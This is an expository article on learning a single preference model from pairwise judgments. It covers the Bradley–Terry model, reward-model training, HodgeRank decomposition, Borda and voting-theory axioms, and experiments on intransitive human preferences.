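# Learning One Preference Structure from Pairwise Judgments and Reusing It Across Domains

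## What does it mean to turn pairwise judgments into one preference model?

Preference learning is a field of statistics and machine learning that infers what people value from their choices. It usually uses pairwise judgments, which state that one of two options is better than the other. When developers train an AI system, the options are usually two answers to the same query, meaning a question or instruction given to the system. Nathan Lambert gives a typical pair in *Lecture 2* of a course on training language models from human feedback. The query asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer says that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones. The other says the color comes from how light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". A judge picks the first, and the developer stores the query, the winner and the loser.

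Developers collect many thousands of pairwise judgments, fit a model to them, and then use it in place of the judges. It is not yet known whether one small model of what people prefer, free of contradictions, can account for a large set of judgments and also predict people's judgments in domains (kinds of task, such as legal advice, cooking or coding) where nobody has collected any.

### Why judges compare instead of grading

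One judge's 4 is another judge's 3, so grades from 1 to 5 are hard to compare across judges, even though they look more informative than a verdict that A is better than B. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) illustrates this with three photographs: a person clearly smiling, a person clearly not smiling, and a borderline face. If raters have to say whether each person is smiling, they split on the borderline face because they draw the line in different places. If they have to say which of two people is smiling more, they can answer for every pair, because they compare the photographs with each other instead of with a private threshold.

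Comparisons also work where no answer key exists. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two different language models. Neither poem is the correct answer, but a reader can still like one better.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought the method to modern neural networks. To train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs, they showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was closer to the goal. They had found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. Contractors needed three to five seconds for each comparison. With 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, a goal that is hard to capture in a handwritten scoring formula.

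In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between comparisons and ratings. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts assigned to each of three categories. Every expert both rated and compared the same paintings on five aspects, such as composition and brush technique. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement between experts was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The advantage remained when Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgments. This check matters because the experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, and the extra data alone could have made the rankings from comparisons steadier. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports a difference in the same direction for image captions, where comparing was also faster. Comparisons seem to give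 cleaner data, though the gain is moderate and the panels are small.

### How judgments train a language model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure that made the method standard. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to work on InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 meant to follow instructions. The contractors first wrote example answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. They then ranked four to nine answers to each query, which gave between six and 36 pairwise judgments per ranking.

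OpenAI used these judgments to train a reward model, a second language model whose last layer outputs a single number for each answer, the latent score, instead of text. Training pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected one's. In the final stage, the first model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model to raise the scores of its answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. People preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

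The reward model can score any number of answers that no person will ever read, so its usefulness depends on how well it predicts people's judgments. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of the contractors who had supplied the training data. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which suggests that the models did about as well as another contractor would have. The models also predicted 69.6% of the choices of contractors whose judgments the researchers had left out of training. This result is encouraging for predicting new people's choices, but it is little evidence about new domains, because those contractors judged the same sorts of query.

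Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs. The best known, direct preference optimization, still assumes the same link between scores and choices, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in their survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*.

### The Bradley–Terry model

That link is the Bradley–Terry model. Give option A a latent score a and option B a latent score b. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is then

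P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference a − b. It turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and as a rises further above b, the probability approaches 100% without reaching it.

The formula is simpler in terms of log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that A beats B are a − b.

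| Score difference (log-odds) | Odds | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% |

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded judgments most probable. The loss for each judgment is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual winner. This loss is 0.31 when the winner's score is one point above the loser's and 1.31 when it is one point below, and training adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss across all judgments.

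The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the data cannot determine their absolute level. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 make the same predictions as 102, 101 and 100. Developers pick a level by convention. For example, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the answers written by contractors averaged zero.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the model to a 1928 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927. In his version, each time a person considers an option, they perceive its true value plus random noise from a normal distribution (the bell curve), and they pick whichever option seems better at that moment. The formula differs only in using the cumulative normal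 curve instead of the logistic one. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the two usually give very similar results on real data.

Suppose judges prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, and nobody has compared A with C. Each result corresponds to log-odds of about 1. Score differences add along a chain, so A is 2 ahead of C, and the model predicts that A will win 88% of the time. Equivalently, the odds multiply, so A's odds against C are 2.72 times 2.72, or about 7.4 to 1. Thurstone's version gives 89%.

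A consistent scale lets us predict preferences between pairs that nobody has judged. This becomes more useful as options are added, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of scores. Fifty paintings form 1,225 pairs, but a Bradley–Terry model needs only 49 free numbers, since one score can be fixed at zero. Zhao and colleagues relied on this and had their experts compare only 612 pairs in each category. In a proxy study, rankings from that many pairs correlated at 0.986 with rankings from all 1,225.

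The 88% is still deduced from an assumption. Judges who actually compared A with C might split evenly or prefer C. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out that comparison data need not come from latent scores, and a fitting procedure will return scores either way. Obtaining scores therefore doesn't show that the scale fits the data, which has to be tested separately.

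### Compact, consistent and reusable

The phrase "one preference model" conflates three claims. A structure is compact if a few parameters or criteria describe it. It is globally consistent if its judgments on different pairs never contradict one another, so there is no cycle where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. It is reusable if it predicts judgments in domains that supplied none of its data. A structure can have any one of these properties without the other two.

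Suppose a judge chooses the more accurate of two answers if their fact-check scores differ by more than five points, and the shorter one otherwise. Answer A scores 90 and has 300 words, B scores 85 and has 200 words, and C scores 80 and has 100 words. B beats A and C beats B because they are shorter, but A beats C because it is more accurate. The rule is simple, yet it produces a cycle, so no set of latent scores can reproduce all three verdicts. Raheja and Pochhi attribute cycles in human preferences to this mechanism, where different attributes decide different comparisons. The judge may also drop the rule in another domain, such as when choosing between two jokes.

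Large reward models are the reverse case, consistent but not compact. A reward model gives each answer to a query one number, so its ranking of those answers cannot contain cycles, even if the judges' choices did. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) examined released reward models with between 0.6 and 72 billion parameters. Having a single output number does not ensure that the ranking will match people's choices in a domain the training data left out.

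A scale can be compact and consistent but still useless for items it doesn't include. Fifty scores for fifty flower-and-bird paintings contain no contradictions, but they don't provide a score for a fifty-first painting or a landscape. Zhao and colleagues note that the units of such a scale are arbitrary and do not allow comparison between categories. They had to add ratings on which the experts closely agreed in order to put the three categories on a common scale.

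A model can also be reusable without having the other two properties. For example, an AI judge, a language model that compares answers in place of a person, might read two answers together and pick a winner without scoring either. It might predict human choices well above chance in a new domain, yet have billions of parameters and give contradictory judgments on some sets of three answers.

### One reward model, many separate scales

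A reward model's training data only compare answers to the same query, never an answer about tenancy law with a joke. This limits how consistent the model's scores are across queries. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states as a proposition that adding a constant, which can differ by query, to the scores of all answers to a query leaves every predicted preference between them unchanged. Suppose two answers to a legal question score 5 and 4, and two jokes answering another query score 2 and 1. Adding ten to both jokes' scores leaves the model's fit to the training data unchanged, but the worse joke now outscores the better legal answer. The comparisons determine a separate scale for each query, and how these scales line up depends on incidental details of training.

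In practice, the differences in reward model score levels between queries are not arbitrary. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled four answers to each of 378 queries, all rated by people for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For each of six reward models, they selected the 30% of answers that the model scored highest. The selected answers had an average helpfulness between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each model score the average score of the other answers to the same query, which preserves the rankings within each query but removes most of the differences in level between queries. Selecting by these adjusted scores lowered average helpfulness for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, so the levels had carried useful information.

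On a second dataset, average human ratings hardly differed from one query to the next, yet differences between queries still accounted for between 34% and 64% of the variation in the models' scores. The Bradley–Terry objective cannot be the only cause, because three of the six models had learned from ratings rather than pairs. We can reasonably read a standard reward model's scores as a ranking of answers to one query. Reading them as a universal measure of quality, on which a 7 for a contract means the same as a 7 for a limerick, requires evidence beyond pairwise judgments.

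### One standard for everything, or a new one for each query

The same few qualities might decide every comparison even if the scores are on separate scales. A shared structure uses one set of weights, dimensions or written criteria for all queries and domains. The alternative is to use per-query criteria, which are worked out anew for each query.

Suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord may keep the deposit because of a repainted kitchen, and someone else asks for a joke about landlords. A shared preference structure might give positive weight to accuracy, detail and politeness. These weights suit the tenant's question, where the better answer gets the law right, explains the exceptions and stays civil. Applied to the joke, they favour a long, courteous and factually careful one, which is probably not funny. Per-query criteria for the tenant's answer would include whether it names the rule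 that applies where the tenant lives and says how to dispute the deduction. For the joke, they would include whether the ending is surprising and whether the joke stops there.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that Bradley–Terry reward models are prone to the first kind of mistake. Each training record shows which answer won but not why. If winning answers tend to be detailed or polite, the model may give those features more weight for every query, including queries where they are irrelevant. This argument describes what can happen in training but does not establish how often it does. A reward model takes both the query and the answer as input, so a large one could in principle learn that detail is useful in answers to tenants but makes jokes worse.

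A shared structure can also use a more general standard, such as "gives the person what they were after", which covers both the tenant and the joke. Before that standard can pick a winner in either case, someone has to work out what the person was after, and that is most of the work of writing per-query criteria. A shared structure has to be specific enough to decide between two answers and general enough to be right about both law and jokes. Per-query criteria avoid this tension, but a person or model has to write new ones for every query, and a mistake about what the query calls for carries through to the verdict.

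## When do judgments fit one scale, and what does the scale mean when they do not?

If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A will beat C 88% of the time. Suppose a developer then compares A with C directly, and A wins only 82% of the comparisons. The order A, B, C still holds, but the prediction was six points too high. Whether the three options fit on one scale depends on whether it has to predict win rates or only rank the options.

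### From a ranking to a scale

The weakest condition is completeness. A judge has complete preferences if, for any two options, the judge either prefers one or finds them equally good. Someone who sees no way to weigh a blunt, accurate answer against a kind, vague one has incomplete preferences. Forced-choice forms hide such cases because they record a verdict anyway.

Transitivity adds that a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A judge who meets both conditions can rank any finite set of options, with ties where needed. Any numbers in the same order will reproduce every judgment, so the numbers show which option is better but not by how much.

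People disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier answers, so statisticians also state conditions on how often each option wins. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that, in the same case, the rate at which A beats C is at least as high as the higher of the other two rates. In the Bradley–Terry model, those two rates determine exactly how often A beats C.

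| Condition | How often A must beat C, given 73% and 73% | Does 82% meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% | Yes |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 73% | Yes |
| Bradley–Terry model | 88% | No |

Strong stochastic transitivity holds in every model, including Thurstone's, where the chance of winning depends only on the score difference and rises with it. A curve that flattens sooner than the logistic one could fit 73%, 73% and 82% with equally spaced scores. So when the Bradley–Terry condition fails, the judgments may still fit one scale with a different curve.

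The Bradley–Terry condition is easiest to check in log-odds. We add the log-odds of each step around a loop from A to B to C and back to A. Here the steps are 1, 1 and −1.5, which sum to 0.5. The last is negative because C's log-odds against A are the negative of A's against C. If the options had scores a, b and c, the steps would be a − b, b − c and c − a, which sum to zero, so no scores fit these log-odds exactly. Conversely, if every loop sums to zero, we can set A's score to zero and find any other option's score by adding log-odds along a path from that option to A, since all such paths give the same answer.

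Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) point out in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* that exchange rates follow the same rule when a market offers no free profit. A trader who changes euros into dollars, dollars into yen and yen back into euros should end up with the original sum. If the judges' odds were exchange rates, the round trip would multiply the trader's money by 2.72 × 2.72 / 4.48, or about 1.65.

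Checking the loop condition takes a lot of data. A loop sum of 0.5 is two standard errors from zero only after about 270 judgments of each pair, by the usual approximation for the error in log-odds. Datasets for training language models often contain one pair of answers per query, judged once. A single pair forms no loop, so the judgment for that query always fits one scale. OpenAI's contractors ranked several answers per query, but the pairs in one person's ranking are always transitive.

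### Separating the scale from the cycles

People's judgments sometimes run in cycles, so it is useful to measure how much of the data a scale accounts for. Jiang and colleagues devised a method for this, now known as HodgeRank. *Hodge Laplacians on graphs* (2015) illustrates a variant of it by ranking 17,770 films from about 100 million ratings by Netflix viewers.

The method treats the options as points and the results as flows between them. Log-odds are one of several ways to measure the flows. The method finds the scores whose differences are closest to the observed flows by minimising the sum of squared errors, with more weight on pairs that have more judgments. If every pair has the same number of judgments, the best scores for A, B and C are 0.83, 0 and −0.83.

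| Pair | Observed log-odds | Consistent part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| A over C | 1.50 | 1.67 | −0.17 |

A cyclic part of −0.17 for A over C is the same as 0.17 for C over A. The cyclic part is therefore 0.17 on each step from A to B to C and back to A, which accounts for the loop sum of 0.5.

The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the total of 4.25. The cyclic part contributes 0.08, or about 2%. Jiang and colleagues call the size of the cyclic part a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. It is small here, so a single scale describes the judgments well, even though it matches no rate exactly. If C had instead beaten A 73% of the time, the consistent part would be zero and all three options would have the same score.

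Jiang and colleagues name the parts with terms from the mathematics of fluids and fields. The consistent part is a gradient, like the slope between points at different heights. The cyclic part divides into curl, which produces nonzero sums around triangles of options, and a harmonic part, which produces them only around longer loops.

Four answers can produce a harmonic part if judges compare only A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A. If the first answer in each pair wins 73% of the time, the results are completely circular, but a check for three-way cycles would find nothing because the data contain no triangle. Jiang and colleagues show a six-option case in which every triangle sums to zero but the outer loop does not. Harmonic parts can arise only when some pairs are missing, because once judges have compared every pair, consistency on all triangles guarantees a scale.

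The type of inconsistency affects how we can use a ranking. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who cannot agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. Most of the inconsistency is then curl among close neighbours, so the ranking reliably separates the two groups but does not reliably order the foods within them. A large harmonic part is more worrying because it can undermine comparisons between options far apart in the ranking.

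### What training finds when no scale fits

Standard reward-model training produces only the scores, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proposes a model that also keeps the cyclic part. Pukdee and colleagues worked out when the scores reproduce the judgments and what the scores represent when they don't.

Their condition for an exact fit is that each answer to a query has a positive strength, and that the odds of one answer beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. A score is the logarithm of a strength. The condition is the loop condition written with products instead of sums, since the ratios of strengths around a loop multiply to 1. It covers only pairs that appear in the data.

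They also prove that one way of building a dataset always meets this condition. The method draws each query's winner from one distribution of answers and, independently, its loser from another. Suppose losers are equally likely to be A, B or C, while winners are A 66.5% of the time, B 24.5% and C 9%. Records in which A beat B are 66.5/24.5, or 2.7, times as common as records in which B beat A, so A's win rate against B is 73%. The same calculation gives A a win rate of 88% against C. In general, an answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability as a winner to its probability as a loser.

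The Bradley–Terry model can fit pairwise data perfectly even when the data doesn't record anyone's preferences. For example, a developer might pair answers from a strong language model with answers from a weak one and always label the strong model's answer the winner, without asking a judge. Each answer's score would then measure how much more likely it is to come from the strong model than from the weak one.

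The converse of the theorem is weaker. If a set of preferences fits the Bradley–Terry model, some scheme of independent draws would produce the same win rates, but the data may have arisen another way. Pukdee and colleagues warn about pairs in which someone made the winner by editing the loser. The two answers in such a pair are far from independent, so the theorem no longer guarantees a fit.

When no exact fit exists, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry model in a precise sense. Suppose A won a share p of its comparisons with B and the model predicts a share q. The average loss on this pair is

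−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

This loss splits into a term that depends only on p, which training cannot change, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. Training minimises the total loss over all judgments, so it minimises the average divergence, with each pair weighted by how often judges compared it.

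This weighting changes the scale. In the A, B, C example, if judges compare A with B as often as B with C, the fitted scores are equally spaced.

| Pairs that judges compare | Score step | Predicted: A over B | Predicted: A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally often | 0.86 | 70% | 85% |
| Never A with C | 1.00 | 73% | 88% |
| Almost only A with C | 0.75 | 68% | 82% |
| *Observed rates* | | *73%* | *82%* |

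The judges have the same preferences in every row. Their scale changes because the developer chose different pairs. (The 0.86 differs slightly from HodgeRank's 0.83 because HodgeRank measures errors in log-odds, and KL divergence measures them in probabilities.)

The choice of pairs can even reverse a ranking. Suppose judges rank four answers A, B, C, D, and the higher-ranked answer wins 73% of the time in every pair. These rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. If the dataset compares only A with D, B with C, and C with D, then A and C each score 1 above D, and B scores 1 above C. The model therefore puts B above A and predicts that B will beat A 73% of the time, when in fact A beats B 73% of the time. Because the compared pairs form no loops, the model fits the data perfectly, and the error can't be detected from the fit.

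A team that compares close rivals and a team that compares the best answers with the worst could therefore get different scales from the same people. This is a problem for reusing a preference model, because a new domain will usually have its own mix of comparisons. The problem disappears if the Bradley–Terry condition holds exactly, as long as there are enough comparisons and they link all the options.

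More data does not eliminate prediction error when preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues simulated two sets of preferences with the same best-fitting scores, only one of which satisfied the model. As the number of judgments rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the best-fitting scores in both cases. The average error in predicted win rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the preferences that satisfied the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points for those that did not.

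### Margin and connectivity

Even when a scale exists, a model trained on limited data may not recover it. Pukdee and colleagues relate the accuracy of a learned ranking to the margin of each pair, which is the difference between the two answers' true scores. A model orders a pair correctly as long as its error in estimating that difference is smaller than the margin, so rough estimates are enough when the true scores are far apart.

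Connectivity describes how well the training comparisons determine the differences that matter at test time. It is low when two candidate scoring functions agree on nearly every training pair but disagree widely on the test pairs, because the data then give little reason to choose between them. For a fixed list of options, connectivity is zero if the comparisons split the list into groups with no comparison between them. The data then don't determine how scores in one group compare with scores in another, as with the scores for separate queries.

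Pukdee and colleagues tested these ideas on four public datasets. They trained a simple linear reward model on 10,000 pairs from each, then tested all four models on general instructions from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. Another reward model, not people, supplied the correct verdicts.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and safety) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
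| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (Reddit posts) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback (general instructions) | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP beat both safety datasets despite its smaller margins, which suggests that its comparisons covered the relevant differences better. UltraFeedback did best, with the largest margins and the second-highest connectivity. But HH-RLHF was slightly less accurate than PKU-SafeRLHF, even though it had larger margins and almost four times the connectivity. These four datasets show that connectivity can help explain failures on new material, but they are too few to predict accuracy from it.

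### One score for many judges

The loop condition can fail even if every judge is consistent. Suppose 31.5% of the judgments come from people who have no preference and choose at random. The rest come from people who fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with A, B and C spaced 1.64 apart. They prefer A to B 84% of the time, B to C 84% and A to C 96%. Pooling the two groups gives 73%, 73% and 82%, the rates from the original example. The loop sums to zero within each group but not in the pooled data.

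The pooled rates cannot show whether they came from two consistent groups or one inconsistent group. Raheja and Pochhi report that, more generally, researchers cannot identify the types of judge in a mixed pool from pairwise judgments alone and need rankings of at least three answers.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what a single score means in such a pool. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model. It may be the judge's identity, or the instruction to judge safety instead of helpfulness. They prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats another option. (The name comes from a voting rule that awards points for each place in a voter's ranking.)

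The best-fitting scores make each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, apart from a small adjustment for a penalty on large scores. An option's predicted wins rise with its score, so options that win more often get higher scores. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, all pairs are compared equally often, and the model can give each option any score.

A Borda ranking can contradict the majority. Suppose 55% of judges rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 55% of the time. B beats A 45% of the time and C every time, so its average win rate is 72.5% against A's 55%, and training puts B first. This may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks B last and 45% of judges rank A last. But the order of two answers then depends on which other answers are in the dataset. If the developer removes C, A comes first.

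Strong stochastic transitivity prevents this conflict. Where it holds, an answer that beats another also does at least as well against every third answer, so its average cannot be lower. The guarantee holds only if all pairs are compared equally often, so it did not apply to the four-answer example.

A more basic limitation is that a pairwise judgment does not record how much the judge cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot includes this information, and 20% gain 20 points. Including it then raises the average benefit by 3.2 points. If the 20% gain only 2 points, including it lowers the average by 0.4. The judgments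 are identical in both cases, with 80% against including it and 20% for.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can recover the average benefit from such data in general. Bradley–Terry training does rank options by average benefit when hidden context acts like random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every option. This assumption may be plausible for lapses of attention, but not for a grant that matters greatly to one group.

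They also looked for these effects in HH-RLHF, where judges compared half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4% of cases, the harmlessness model in 3.7%, and the combined model in 25.1%. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so dropping the helpfulness data would not solve the problem.

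Their alternative model gives each answer a range of possible scores. A wide range suggests that hidden context affects the answer. In one version, the share of harmful answers preferred fell to 13.4% when the model judged each answer by the low end of its range. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard combined model.

### When a fitted score overrides unanimous judges

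The Borda result holds for a model that can give every option its own score. A reward model that must score new answers cannot do this, because it has to calculate scores from their features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest such model, in which a score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They assume that each judge's ranking also follows from some weighted sum.

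Ge and colleagues test Bradley–Terry training against two principles from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if every judge prefers A to B, A gets the higher score. When the majority's verdicts on all pairs form a ranking that a weighted sum can produce, pairwise majority consistency requires the model to produce that ranking. They prove that Bradley–Terry training can violate both principles, even when the data include every judge's complete ranking. The result also holds for a broad family of similar loss functions.

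*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure of Pareto optimality using an example with one judge and three answers. We can call the answers' two features detail and accuracy, and suppose the judge cares ten times as much about accuracy. A long answer is far more detailed than a plain one and equally accurate. A careful answer is slightly less detailed than the plain one and slightly more accurate. The long answer's advantage in detail is so large that the judge ranks it first, followed by the careful answer and then the plain one.

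Now suppose the model has a limited total weight to divide between the features. Two of the three comparisons involve the long answer, and both depend on a large difference in detail. The model reduces its loss most by putting nearly all the weight on detail. It then scores the careful answer below the plain one, although the only judge prefers the careful answer.

With no limit on the weights, the model could fit a single judge by scaling up that judge's own weights until it predicted every verdict with near certainty. When several judges disagree about a pair, a larger score difference increases the loss on the minority's judgments, so training keeps the weights small, much as a limit would. Common or large differences between answers then affect the weights most, and the model may get a small difference wrong even if all the judges agree on it.

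The violation of Pareto optimality occurs only when the scores are restricted. Ge and colleagues cite earlier work showing that Bradley–Terry fitting respects unanimous preferences when each option can have any score. Majority consistency can fail even without that restriction, as in the example where 55% of judges preferred A to each rival but training ranked B first.

The last layer of a large reward model is a weighted sum of features, but the rest of the network computes those features, so they are not fixed. Hollender and Kraiczy show that Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomial scores of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with limits on their parameters. These are worst cases, with answers placed to cause the failure, and they do not show how often it happens in practice. Large groups of judges also rarely agree unanimously. Hollender and Kraiczy consider Pareto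 optimality more relevant when the "judges" are a few written standards, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and one answer is better by all of them.

The proposed remedies change either the fitting rule or the data. Ge and colleagues propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers only the answers that a weighted sum can put there without overriding a unanimous preference, and picks the one that wins the most majority contests. The rule satisfies both principles, but Ge and colleagues offer it as theory and did not aim to outperform existing training. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual training and prove that it respects unanimous preferences under idealised conditions, where the compared answers differ evenly in all directions and by the same amount. Even under these conditions, the training can contradict a consistent majority.

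Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note an incorrect value in Ge and colleagues' proof and say it can be corrected without changing the result. Their method adds a small individual adjustment to the weighted sum of each answer in the dataset, so that the combined scores satisfy the axioms. New answers have no such adjustment, so the method also penalises the weighted sum for each unanimous or majority preference that it gets wrong by itself. On a real dataset with separate records for each judge, the weighted sum alone produced 16% fewer violations than one fitted by Bradley–Terry training.

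## Are people's judgments consistent enough?

Judgments can form a cycle even when nobody has cyclic preferences. A judge may misread an answer or change their mind between comparisons. Pooling verdicts from judges who disagree can also produce a cycle. Psychologists and economists have long argued over whether one person's preferences can really be cyclic, and most of their evidence comes from people choosing repeatedly between the same gambles.

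### Gambles that invite a cycle

The psychologist Amos Tversky published the best-known of these experiments in 1969. He used five gambles, each with a single prize. With the prizes converted to 2007 dollars, they look like this:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $28.00 | $8.17 |
| b | 8/24 | $26.60 | $8.87 |
| c | 9/24 | $25.20 | $9.45 |
| d | 10/24 | $23.80 | $9.92 |
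| e | 11/24 | $22.40 | $10.27 |

Neighbouring gambles differ by only 1/24 in the chance of winning. Someone may ignore such a small difference and choose the larger prize, preferring a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. The gap between a and e is four times as large, so the same person may prefer e to a, completing a cycle. The judge who looked at accuracy only when fact-check scores differed by more than five points produced a cycle in the same way.

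Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept eight who seemed prone to cycles. They chose between each of the ten pairs of gambles 20 times, with other gambles in between so they would not remember their earlier choices. He treated a person as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it in most trials. Some participants' majority choices formed cycles, and Tversky concluded that individuals can have intransitive preferences.

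Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that a person's majority choices can form a cycle even if the person never has a cyclic preference. They imagine a professor who meets a student three times a week and always picks the meeting place closest to where she has just taught. On Mondays this ranks the places A, B, C, on Wednesdays B, C, A, and on Fridays C, A, B. Across the week, she therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

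They therefore test a different claim, that a person has some strict ranking at the moment of each choice, though the ranking may change from one choice to the next. This permits majority cycles but still rules some results out. Suppose someone chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. They rank B above A at most 10% of the time and C above B at most 10% of the time. For at least the remaining 80%, their ranking is A, B, C, so they must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The general condition is the triangle inequality:

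P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

If both rates are 73%, A must beat C at least 46% of the time. The 82% observed in the earlier example is well above that minimum, and A could even lose narrowly to C and still meet it.

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data, six of the eight participants had choice rates outside the permitted range, but only one participant's violation was statistically significant. They also reanalysed 107 sets of group data from other studies and found four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level. They then repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students and added two further sets of gambles. One student violated the condition significantly, in two of the three sets. In simulations, the test detected 77% of randomly chosen violations, so low statistical power is unlikely to explain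 all these results.

They also warn against measuring inconsistency by counting cycles. If someone's pairwise judgments follow a ranking of 102 options except for one reversed pair, that reversal creates a single three-way cycle when only one option lies between the two, but 100 when the two are first and last in the ranking.

This defence of human rationality doesn't help much in building a single scale. The professor's choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, and the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores for her three meeting places are equal. A model could predict her choices only if it also had the day as an input. Much of the apparent irrationality in preference data may come from missing context like this, but a model without that context will fail in the same way whether or not the judge is rational.

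### Telling slips from real cycles

Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, argues that choice rates alone cannot show whether someone has cyclic preferences. Three imaginary people illustrate the problem:

| Person | A over B | B over C | C over A | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality | Real cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches between three rankings, like the professor | 67% | 67% | 67% | Fails | Holds | Never |
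| Always ranks A, B, C, but slips in 10%, 10% and 30% of choices | 90% | 90% | 30% | Holds | Fails | Never |
| Switches between a cycle, the reverse cycle and the ranking A, B, C | 67% | 67% | 33% | Holds | Holds | Two-thirds of the time |

Birnbaum solves this by asking each question twice within a short session. He assumes that people do not change their minds during a session, so a reversal must be a slip. If a person slips with probability e, their two answers differ when exactly one is a slip, which has probability 2e(1 − e). Someone who reverses 18% of their choices therefore has a slip rate of 10%. Their preferences may still change from one session to the next.

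Three gambles allow eight patterns of preference, of which six are rankings and two are cycles. Birnbaum estimates how often a person holds each pattern, then refits the model without cycles. If the fit is significantly worse, he concludes that some of the cycles were real.

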